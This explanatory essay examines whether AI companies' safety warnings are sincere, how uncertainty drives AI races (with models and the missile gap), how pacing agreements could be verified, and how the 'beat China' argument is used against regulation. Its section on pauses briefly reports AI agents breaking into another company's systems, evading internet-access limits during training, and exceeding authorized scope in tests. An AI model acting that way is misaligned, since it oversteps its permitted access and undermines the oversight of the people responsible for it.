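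A company that used safety only as a sales pitch would probably have given in. Still, the refusal may have won Anthropic some customers and recruits, and it concerned surveillance and weapons, not loss of control. It shows that Anthropic will accept losses for some of its principles. It also counts against the distraction theory, since the dispute was about how governments could use Anthropic's existing models.

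The evidence on regulation is harder to interpret. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes critics who accuse Anthropic of claiming to support strong oversight while opposing independent agencies, whistleblower protections and enforcement before harm occurs. They also accuse Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of falsely claiming that New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, would hurt small companies.

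If the critics are right, Anthropic looks less sincere, but it also looks less like a company that wants to burden small rivals, because Clark was objecting to that burden. The speed limits that Amodei proposed would mainly bind the leading developers. However, the fixed cost of outside evaluators or safety tests is small for a company worth about a trillion dollars and could be large for a newcomer, so a self-interested motive remains possible.

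### The pauses and the outside evaluators

Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September it announced a broader pause after an agent got around limits on its internet access during training. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, for several weeks.

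These decisions involved a real sacrifice. In late October, thezvi thought Anthropic clearly had the best models and would keep that lead at least until OpenAI's next releases. By that assessment, OpenAI had held back a new model while a competitor was ahead.

But a company that did not believe its own warnings would probably have paused too. An AI agent that breaks into other companies' computers is a faulty product as well as a warning about the future, and OpenAI faced public scrutiny after the break-in. Pausing in response therefore reveals little about what a company thinks of AI's long-term dangers. Most of the pauses were also short.

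The two companies' promises to accept embedded evaluators could be a better signal, because outsiders might find problems that a company would prefer to hide. The burden of such a promise depends on its terms. Evaluators who can delay a release or publish without permission could be a heavy burden on a company that cuts corners, while those who only give private advice would be almost none.

### The pledge to pause alone

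Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy tied the development of more capable models to stronger safeguards, and many people understood it as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. In *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, itbb reports that one critic said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast".

As itbb points out, the original policy implied a pause, but Anthropic never explicitly promised one, and it reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, then cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

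The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic revised the policy so that it would pause for lack of adequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported. In June, the company said it favoured a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026).

itbb notes that Anthropic was worth more each time it loosened the policy. This is suggestive, but its valuation rose so steadily that almost any decision it made would fit the same pattern. A sincere company could also have made the February change, if it believed that careless rivals would overtake it during a pause. A cynical company could even have kept the pledge for its publicity value and broken it when the time came.

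The change does show that such pledges are weak evidence, because Anthropic could withdraw this one by itself, before it had given up much to keep it. The same caution applies to Amodei's promise, made when the shares began trading on 19 November, to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that AI systems are safe and will stay under human control. He mentioned no exception for rivals, but the policy still contains one.

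### Spending that makes a pause harder

Anthropic's investment has kept growing since Amodei called for a slower pace. The company released two new versions of Claude on 9 November, although it limits one, Mythos 5.2, to vetted organisations. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its share sale had closed with 1.127 billion shares sold, worth about $93.5 billion at the offer price. About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders.

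Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the amended filing also disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. That is about eleven years of revenue at October's rate. Anthropic must pay for much of the computing whether it uses it or not, and Mills notes that missing some payments could trigger defaults on other debts.

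Of the total, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, or roughly $190 million a day. If Anthropic left all its computers idle for two weeks, it would waste about $2.7 billion. A pause in training alone would cost less, because the company could use the spare capacity to serve customers, but a long pause that cut its revenue could leave it unable to make these payments.

In one respect these contracts are the opposite of a costly signal of caution, because they make stopping more expensive for Anthropic than continuing. That expense would also make a long pause more convincing if one ever happened. Anthropic's argument for staying at the frontier of AI development reasonably defends some of the spending, but the same argument could be used to justify almost any amount.

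Anthropic's founders will jointly control 50.1% of the votes through a special share, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). An independent trust elects most of the board, but thezvi reads the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule it. If Anthropic fails to slow down when its own tests suggest it should, the founders will have made that choice, and pressure from new shareholders will not be much of an excuse.

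### Why sincerity is so hard to test

Some people in the industry clearly believe the warnings they give. Coxon resigned before he had earned any Anthropic shares, which he would have had little reason to do if he didn't believe the warnings. But his resignation is only indirect evidence of what the executives who stayed believe.

For those executives, the argument that someone else would build AI anyway makes sincere belief and ordinary ambition hard to tell apart from outside. Either motive would lead a company to raise as much money as it can, release competitive models, fix faults that become public and ask for rules that bind everyone. The record is therefore evidence against distraction and legal protection as general explanations for the warnings, and against advertising as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show whether a developer is frightened and feels it has to race or is ambitious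 and finds the fear useful.

A long delay that no scandal had prompted would be a better test. If embedded evaluators raised serious doubts about a finished model, and the company held it back for six months while its rivals released theirs, ambition would be a poor explanation for the delay. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet done this.

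## How uncertainty about rivals keeps a race going

A developer or state that cannot see a rival's progress has reason to assume the worst and cut its precautions, which gives the rival reason to do the same. More information does not always help. In one influential model of such a race, teams that learn they are nearly level take greater risks. But proof that a rival was keeping an agreement could let both sides slow down.

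### How the cycle works

Suppose developer A has a new model almost ready and would like to test it for three more months. A doesn't know whether its rival B is three weeks or a year behind, or how carefully B tests. A can finish testing and keep its lead if B is a year behind, but not if B is three weeks behind. A thinks losing the lead would be worse than cutting its testing short unnecessarily, so it plans as if B is close and tests for only two weeks.

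B sees only that A released its model sooner than expected. A may be further ahead or less careful than B thought, and either way B has reason to shorten its own tests. A then sees B hurrying and concludes that its own hurry was justified, although both would have preferred three months of testing.

Political scientists call the general problem the security dilemma. When a state takes steps to protect itself, other states feel less safe and do the same, and everyone ends up in more danger. This can happen even if no state wants to attack another. The blog post *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* says that "what one considers reasonable hedging appears to others as aggression".

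The race for the atomic bomb shows how ignorance of a rival can affect precautions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the US government to delay. His colleagues calculated that this was improbable, but some worry remained until after the first test. The government pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

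### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Soon afterwards the Soviets launched the world's first two satellites. American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority and might be a "crash" effort. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged American fears by claiming that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages".

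Many Americans came to believe that a "missile gap" favoured the Soviet Union. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA memorandum, records what each agency had forecast the year before. By the middle of 1961 the estimates ranged from "a few" launchers to 125, and the agreed range of 50 to 100 was probably too high, according to an official paper in the State Department's historical records. A new estimate that September sharply lowered the agreed range. It appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

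| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBMs or launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| US Air Force forecast, 1960 | 200 |
| CIA forecast, 1960 | 150 |
| US Army and Navy forecast, 1960 | 50 |
| Agreed US estimate for mid-1961 | 50 to 100 |
| Revised US estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Actual number, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues | 4 |

The United States had about 40 missiles of its own by then, so there was a gap, but in America's favour.

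An internal CIA history (1975) blamed the American error about Soviet missiles on "an information gap of major proportions". According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), the Soviet Union did all it could to keep the data secret. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* adds that Americans compared the missiles the United States had already planned with forecasts of what the Soviet Union might build. British analysts had very similar raw intelligence but came closer to the truth about ICBMs, so the American error came from assumptions as well as missing facts.

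Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that the first successful spy satellite mission, in August 1960, reduced the uncertainty about Soviet missiles, but that satellite photographs settled the question only in late 1961. Before then, nobody could rule out missiles hidden in unexplored parts of Siberia.

The case fits the security dilemma imperfectly, because in a security dilemma each side misreads the other's innocent precautions, whereas Khrushchev was bluffing. The United States also kept building after it learned in 1961 that it was ahead, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000 ICBMs. Better information may not change much once a government has funded factories and made promises to voters.

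### A model of racing teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of teams competing to create the first very powerful AI. The model has five ingredients:

- There are *n* teams.
- Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
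- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

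The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping all precautions. This will seldom change the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it usually can if they range from 0 to 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. In the table, *x* is a team's own capability and *Δ* is the gap between the two most capable teams. Safety cannot exceed 1.

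| What teams know | Safety level chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*), or 0 if µ ≥ *en* |
| Their own capability | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) if µ < *en* − *e* + 1; otherwise (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | *Δ*/*e*, for the leading team | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if µ < *e*; otherwise 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ) |

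The formula for teams that know nothing comes from comparing the expected gain and loss from a small cut in safety, *d*. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by *d*/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so the team expects to gain *d* × *s* × *e*/µ. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and the cut adds a risk of *d* in those cases, for an expected loss of *d*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*).

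### Two teams, worked through

Take two teams with the greatest possible enmity, so *n* = 2 and *e* = 1, and let capabilities range from 0 to 2.

If neither team knows anything, each chooses a safety level of 2/(1 × 2) = 1. Both are completely careful, and the chance of disaster is zero.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. Weak teams take big risks because they will probably lose otherwise, while strong teams can be careful and still have a good chance of winning. The more capable team still wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is 1/3.

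If each competitor knows both its own capability and its rival's, the leader must ensure that the rival could not overtake it even by dropping all precautions, so its level of safety can be no higher than the size of its lead. In a quarter of cases the lead is more than 1 and the leader is completely safe. In the other three-quarters the chance of disaster averages 5/9, so the overall chance is 5/12, or about 42%.

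The danger rises from 0% to 33% to 42% as the teams learn more. For example, suppose their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.4. If the teams can't see each other's capabilities, the stronger one chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. If they can, its lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. But if the capabilities are 1.5 and 0.3, seeing them reduces the chance of disaster from 25% to zero.

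Knowledge of capabilities thus makes close races more dangerous and one-sided races safer. The overall effect depends on the numbers, as the formulas show for some other cases:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Know nothing | Know own capability | Know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
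| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More information does not always increase the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, although they conclude that it does. Total ignorance is never the most dangerous condition, but when enmity is low and skill matters little, as in the fourth row, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every condition. Someone who uses the race frame to say that a rival's victory would end freedom is claiming, in the model's terms, that enmity (*e*) is close to 1. If others believe this, they will accept more risk to win.

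Total ignorance is also hard to arrange. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to it because they knew their own resources but not how difficult AI would be to build. Developers in 2026 know far more about what their next model is likely to achieve, so the useful comparison for them is between knowing only their own position and knowing everyone's.

### What luck changes

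In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck for a race between two states. If a state's capability minus its safety level is *k*, and its rival's is *j*, its chance of winning is

exp(*mk*) / (exp(*mk*) + exp(*mj*)).

The number *m* determines how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time if *m* is 1 and 65% if *m* is 6. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the older one, in which the leader always wins.

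Luck can reverse this result. In the researchers' main example, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities up to 1.44, the race is more dangerous when states know each other's capability than when each knows only its own, but only if *m* is above 6. Below that, knowing each other's capability makes the race safer. When luck matters a lot, a state that finds itself level with its rival gains little by cutting corners, while a state that finds itself far behind may still give up. The race is still at least as safe when states don't know even their own capability as when each knows only its own.

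Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it tends to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the United States was spending heavily in secret. If AI follows the same pattern, making rivals' capabilities public would become riskier as superintelligence gets closer.

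The researchers also model a race in which the loser's precautions affect everyone's safety. This fits AI better than a race in which only the winner can cause a disaster, since every frontier developer runs powerful models. The danger goes up whatever the states know, because each state's caution puts only that state at a disadvantage but makes its rival safer too.

### Capability and compliance are different things to know

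During the missile gap, ignorance made Americans build faster, which seems to contradict the idea that knowledge can be dangerous. Part of the explanation is that the two countries were far apart in missile strength. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States might not have raced if the Soviet Union had credibly revealed how few missiles it had. They contrast this with the space race, where the public launch of Sputnik showed two close rivals where they stood, and both sped up. The contrast is imperfect because the same Soviet rocket launches in 1957 raised fears about both missiles and space.

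The main reason is that the models include only information about how capable rivals are. Every team in them is already racing, every team knows this, and none can make an agreement, so a team can never learn that its rival has stopped racing or is keeping a promise. The satellite photographs revealed more than capability. By showing that Siberia was not full of launchers, they also gave Americans reason to doubt that there was a crash programme.

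Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder trust and so make agreements harder to reach. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that information plays a different role when agreements are possible, because each state can then make its own restraint conditional on the other's.

A simpler game shows what knowledge of compliance can do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give each outcome of a two-country race a value. They start with the values that they attribute to supporters of racing and end with their own:

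| Outcome | Supporters of racing | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 5 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

The middle column shows a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would prefer that neither raced, but each does better by racing whatever its rival does, so no assurance about the rival can change that choice. The right-hand column shows a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. Here each country does best by matching what it expects the other to do, whether that is racing or holding back.

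Let *q* be the chance that the rival holds back. With the values on the right, holding back is worth 5*q* on average and racing is worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better when *q* is above one-third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the exact threshold is illustrative. But the example shows why countries that both prefer restraint may still race if neither is confident enough that the other will hold back.

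Their conclusion depends heavily on the value of mutual restraint. They first lower the value of racing alone to 3 and of a mutual race to 1, while mutual restraint is still worth 3. With those numbers, a country that races never does worse than one that holds back. They then raise the value of mutual restraint to 5, on the grounds that cooperation and perhaps deterrence would make it safer. Someone who doubts that cooperation would work can therefore accept most of their case against racing and still want to race.

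The distinction between capability and compliance also applies to the developers' proposals of late 2026. OpenAI's published perplexity figures are about capability, and on their own they might show the leading developers only that they are nearly level. Embedded evaluators could report on a developer's precautions, which its rivals need to know about before they can safely take more of their own.

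### The case that the United States must race China

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the case for an American race rests on four assumptions. The first two are that AGI is possible soon and that whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. The other two are that America's security depends on who gains that advantage and that another country, most likely China, is already racing or soon will be.

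If all four are true, slowing down unilaterally looks reckless. Supporters add that AGI could bring enormous medical and economic benefits, and that it is better to have them sooner. They also argue that a slowdown would delay safety research, because researchers need capable models to study and may soon need them as assistants. If AI systems start to improve themselves quickly, even a short lead could become a very large one.

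Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most influential version of this argument in 2024. He wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake", and he treated the danger of losing control as a further reason to race. He argued that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to make AI safe and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

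Armstrong and colleagues' model gives some support to the view that a large lead allows more caution. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level rises with its lead. But the leader has to know that its lead is large, and has to keep it while its rival has a strong incentive to catch up.

The United States may find it difficult to keep its lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five levels of computer security, on which only the top level can resist the most determined attacks by powerful states. In 2025 AI companies were generally thought to be at the second or third level. A rival could steal a finished model, train its own on answers from the leader's models or sabotage the leader's data centres. The United States would also have to choose to use its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence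 would be properly aligned.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Whether an AI race is under way depends on what counts as a race. Chinese and American companies compete for customers, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing more narrowly, as developing AI mainly to reach AGI before others do. They argue that no such race was under way in 2025, because governments invested little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. A state in an all-out race would probably have stopped much of this.

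Rendall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in October 2026. They note that the two countries have not adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also rely on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, who found no support for the claim that China is racing to superintelligence in its government's public statements, known investments or the way it concentrates resources. He concluded that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors may believe the story, while others may profit from it. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in the outcome exaggerated foreign threats.

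The United States hasn't consistently behaved like a country in a race either. It repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

This evidence is enough to reject the claim that China is obviously racing, but not to rule out that it is racing. Rendall and colleagues mostly cite Western analysts, not Chinese documents, and limit their conclusion to what China says and does in public. According to an October 2025 news report they cite, people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. A secret programme would leave few public traces, although it would still need chips, electricity and buildings. American analysts in 1960 faced the same problem with Siberia, and they mistakenly treated a possibility they couldn't exclude as a fact they had to plan for.

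China's intentions may also change in response to America's. If the race is a stag hunt, a Chinese government that expects the United States to race has reason to race too, even if it would rather not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if it were certain its rival would race regardless, because they think no government is ever certain of that.

### What a race would add to the danger

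Two of the three dangers of racing that Rendall and colleagues identify are familiar from older arms races. The United States could lose. It could also provoke a war, because neither side could measure the other's AI power. Either side might fight because it thought it would win, or attack first because it expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge reasons for doubt, however. Leaders may not take superintelligence seriously enough to fight over it, and both countries have nuclear weapons.

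Both countries could lose control of the AI they build, a danger specific to this technology. A race leaves less time to solve the alignment problem and moves people and computers from safety research to capability research. It also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice mistakes. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang fear that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind.

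The risk of losing control of AI also weakens the argument for winning. A country gains a decisive strategic advantage only if it controls its AI. The faster it pushes the AI to improve itself, the less certain that control becomes, so the strategy most likely to win the race may also make winning less valuable. The strength of this objection depends on how difficult alignment turns out to be. If ordinary engineering is enough, a country could race and still keep control.

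### What verification would have to reveal

Pacing is stable only if each side can check that the other is keeping to it. Verification means any method of finding out whether a party is meeting its obligations. In the stag hunt, it makes each side more confident that the other will hold back. Enforcement penalizes cheating, which lowers the reward for racing alone, so each side needs less confidence in the other to hold back itself. If sanctions cut that reward from 3 to 1, the confidence needed falls from one-third to one-fifth.

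An agreement to slow frontier AI development would need answers to at least four questions:

- *Are there any hidden projects?* Inspecting the known data centres is not enough if a rival has others. Training the most advanced models still takes huge numbers of chips in a few places, which makes large projects fairly easy to find.
- *What are the known computers doing?* The same data centre can serve customers or train a new model. Checking public releases would also miss any self-improvement that relies on unreleased models.
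- *Are the precautions real?* Inspectors would have to see test results and safeguards inside the company.
- *Would others discover cheating in time?* Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cheat needs six months to gain a decisive lead. If inspectors need two months to notice and the other side needs two more to respond, cheating fails. If noticing takes five months, it succeeds.

Countries have good reason to refuse such inspections because inspectors could learn valuable secrets. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the central research problem as proving compliance while revealing as little else as possible. The models of racing teams suggest another reason to limit what inspectors report. Confirming to each side that the other is below an agreed limit supports restraint, but telling both exactly how close they are could tempt them to break the agreement.

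Even good verification might not stay effective. As developers learn to train models more efficiently, dangerous systems will need fewer chips and become harder for inspectors to detect. Rendall and colleagues expect that widely available hardware will eventually be enough to build superintelligence. In that case, a pacing agreement could gain time for safety research but could not replace that research.

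Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states threaten to sabotage any project that comes close to superintelligence, to deter anyone from trying to build it. This would not require a treaty, but states would still need good information about each other's projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state firing missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes its rival is training a dangerous system there. They are undecided about the plan, partly because they think a race could also lead to nuclear war.

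Some cooperation requires less trust. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leading country shares other technology in return. Both keep to the bargain because it serves their interests. Countries could also share alignment methods without any agreement, since no country gains if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, while the two countries still aimed those weapons at each other.

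## The argument from competition with China and how the public answers it

American politicians and companies often oppose AI safety rules by saying that the rules would let China win. Most Americans think it is at least somewhat important that their country leads in AI, but large majorities choose safety when pollsters make them pick one. Researchers don't seem to have tested by experiment how much the argument changes people's minds.

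### From a sales pitch to the president

In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to that year. In its account, Altman warned US intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public funding so that OpenAI could compete. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

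The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the same comparison in 2024, recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). Anyone who accepts this comparison with the wartime race for the atomic bomb has partly accepted that AGI is a kind of weapon and that coming second means defeat.

Opponents of regulation were already citing competition with China to argue against particular bills. California's SB 1047 would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

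In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He said the United States would beat China through innovation and should not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) records that the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell also wanted to "win against China", and that Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". In the same month, supporters of the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would lose the race without it. Despite this argument, the Senate dropped the ban almost unanimously.

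President Trump has relied on the argument from competition with China more heavily than anyone. He rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei called for one in September 2026, but said that guardrails could be added, according to Ingham (2026), in *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits*. On 14 September he went further, writing that the only guardrails AI needed were "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". It was the third time in three days that he had resisted calls for safety rules, according to Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*.

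MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’* reports that Trump argued in the same series of posts that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and that restrictions would help China, because "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He also wrote that the United States was leading every other country "by a lot". If so, the race is a weak reason to avoid caution, since a country that is far ahead is best placed to spend time on safety.

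Other Republicans were less absolute. Vice President JD Vance said the administration wanted to regulate AI "smartly" while competing with China, according to Black Enterprise's *Trump Condemns Warnings From AI Experts As A ‘Sick Conspiracy’* (2026). Cruz had earlier accepted the need for "rules and guardrails" but called efforts to slow AI development an "impossible endeavor".

### How a safety rule becomes a concession

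Suppose Congress is considering a rule that requires three months of independent tests before a company releases a powerful new model. Legislators who weren't thinking about a race with China would weigh the danger the tests would prevent against the delay. A speaker who frames AI development as a race asks what China would do with those three months. The discussion then leaves out the model's dangers and treats the delay as an advantage for China.

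Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this belief turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into "binary questions of national survival".

Some people also use the competition with China to cast suspicion on those who want rules. Trump wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. A month earlier, the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* had claimed that China appeared to be stoking opposition to American data centres. When Senator Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists, the head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said that lawmakers like him were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign. Such a campaign may exist,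 but the data centre opponents Quinnipiac interviewed mostly gave local reasons, such as their electricity bills.

People have used the goal of beating China to support opposite policies. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China to stay ahead. Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world, and David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Which policy serves that goal better depends on facts about chips, such as how soon Chinese factories could make replacements for American chips.

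Companies have also used the argument to support requests that have little to do with safety. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its 2025 advice to the government on AI policy, including in its request for looser copyright rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, has described how the race argument is used against antitrust and privacy rules. Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

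Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has studied the rhetoric of an AI race with China for years. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as writing that many prominent promoters of the race story stand to benefit from it through investments and looser rules. He adds that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. His later paper with three colleagues, *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), traces how technology companies used the story to win military contracts and lighter regulation. Transformer's summary of the paper gives the example of Aschenbrenner, who published his case for an American race and then started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres. The fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

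A financial interest doesn't make an argument wrong, and a person who sincerely expects AI to decide the world's future has good reason to invest in it. Critics of the race frame have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder once gave $30 million to OpenAI and has close links with Anthropic. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, is suspicious of both camps. He thinks fear of a Chinese victory helps defence contractors sell weapons, and that the safety rules leading AI companies support would burden smaller competitors.

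Talk of a race could do harm even if no race existed. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, considers the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race, including less care over safety and a greater chance of conflict. A small piece of evidence comes from an AI conference in Shanghai that the policy researcher Samm Sacks attended in July 2025. The White House had just published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

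### Does giving up safety rules help a country win?

Abiri argues that deregulation would help a country in a race only if a lead lasts, safety rules slow companies down a lot, and moving faster makes the country more secure. He does not ask whether there is a race.

He doubts that leads last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If rivals catch up that quickly, moving a few months faster gains little. But a defender of the race could use the same figures to argue that any delay would erase such a small lead. They disagree about whether being first for a few months matters, which it does a great deal if the leader's AI can rapidly improve itself, and much less if AI spreads through the economy gradually, as electricity did.

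Abiri argues that clear regulation reduces uncertainty and often helps innovation. Much of the research he cites is about environmental rules, which are an imperfect guide to AI regulation. A car maker can respond to a limit on exhaust fumes by designing a better engine, but a rule that holds back a finished AI model for testing necessarily delays its release. Other rules would barely burden AI developers. For example, Abiri wants companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, which would make biological weapons harder to build and would not slow AI development.

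His best argument is that a country can become less secure by moving faster, because AI models are software that rivals can steal or copy. If an American company rushes out a model that can help people make weapons, America's enemies may soon have the same help. The argument doesn't show that every safety rule is justified, though.

### The case for the race frame

Ordinary competition over military power, markets and technical standards would be enough to support the defenders' case, which doesn't depend on superintelligence or on China racing to build it.

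The military argument is that a country with inferior AI may be unable to defend itself. Axios quoted Sacks in 2025 as saying that "the armies of the future are gonna be drones and robots". A country that fell behind could depend on others for its weapons or its protection. Some analysts also fear that advanced AI could find the submarines and mobile missile launchers that deter a nuclear attack. Rendall and colleagues note the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence. Kennedy (2025), in *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World*, adds that China makes its companies share sensitive information with the state and uses civilian technology to build up its military. A Chinese lead in commercial AI could therefore become a military lead too.

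The economic argument is that countries which build their networks and services on Chinese technology will keep buying it. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* notes that China has built telecommunications networks and data centres around the world and that demand for its technology is rising. But R Street, a free-market think tank, says other countries are pushing out American companies because of poorly communicated export controls and trade disputes, which are American policies but not AI safety rules.

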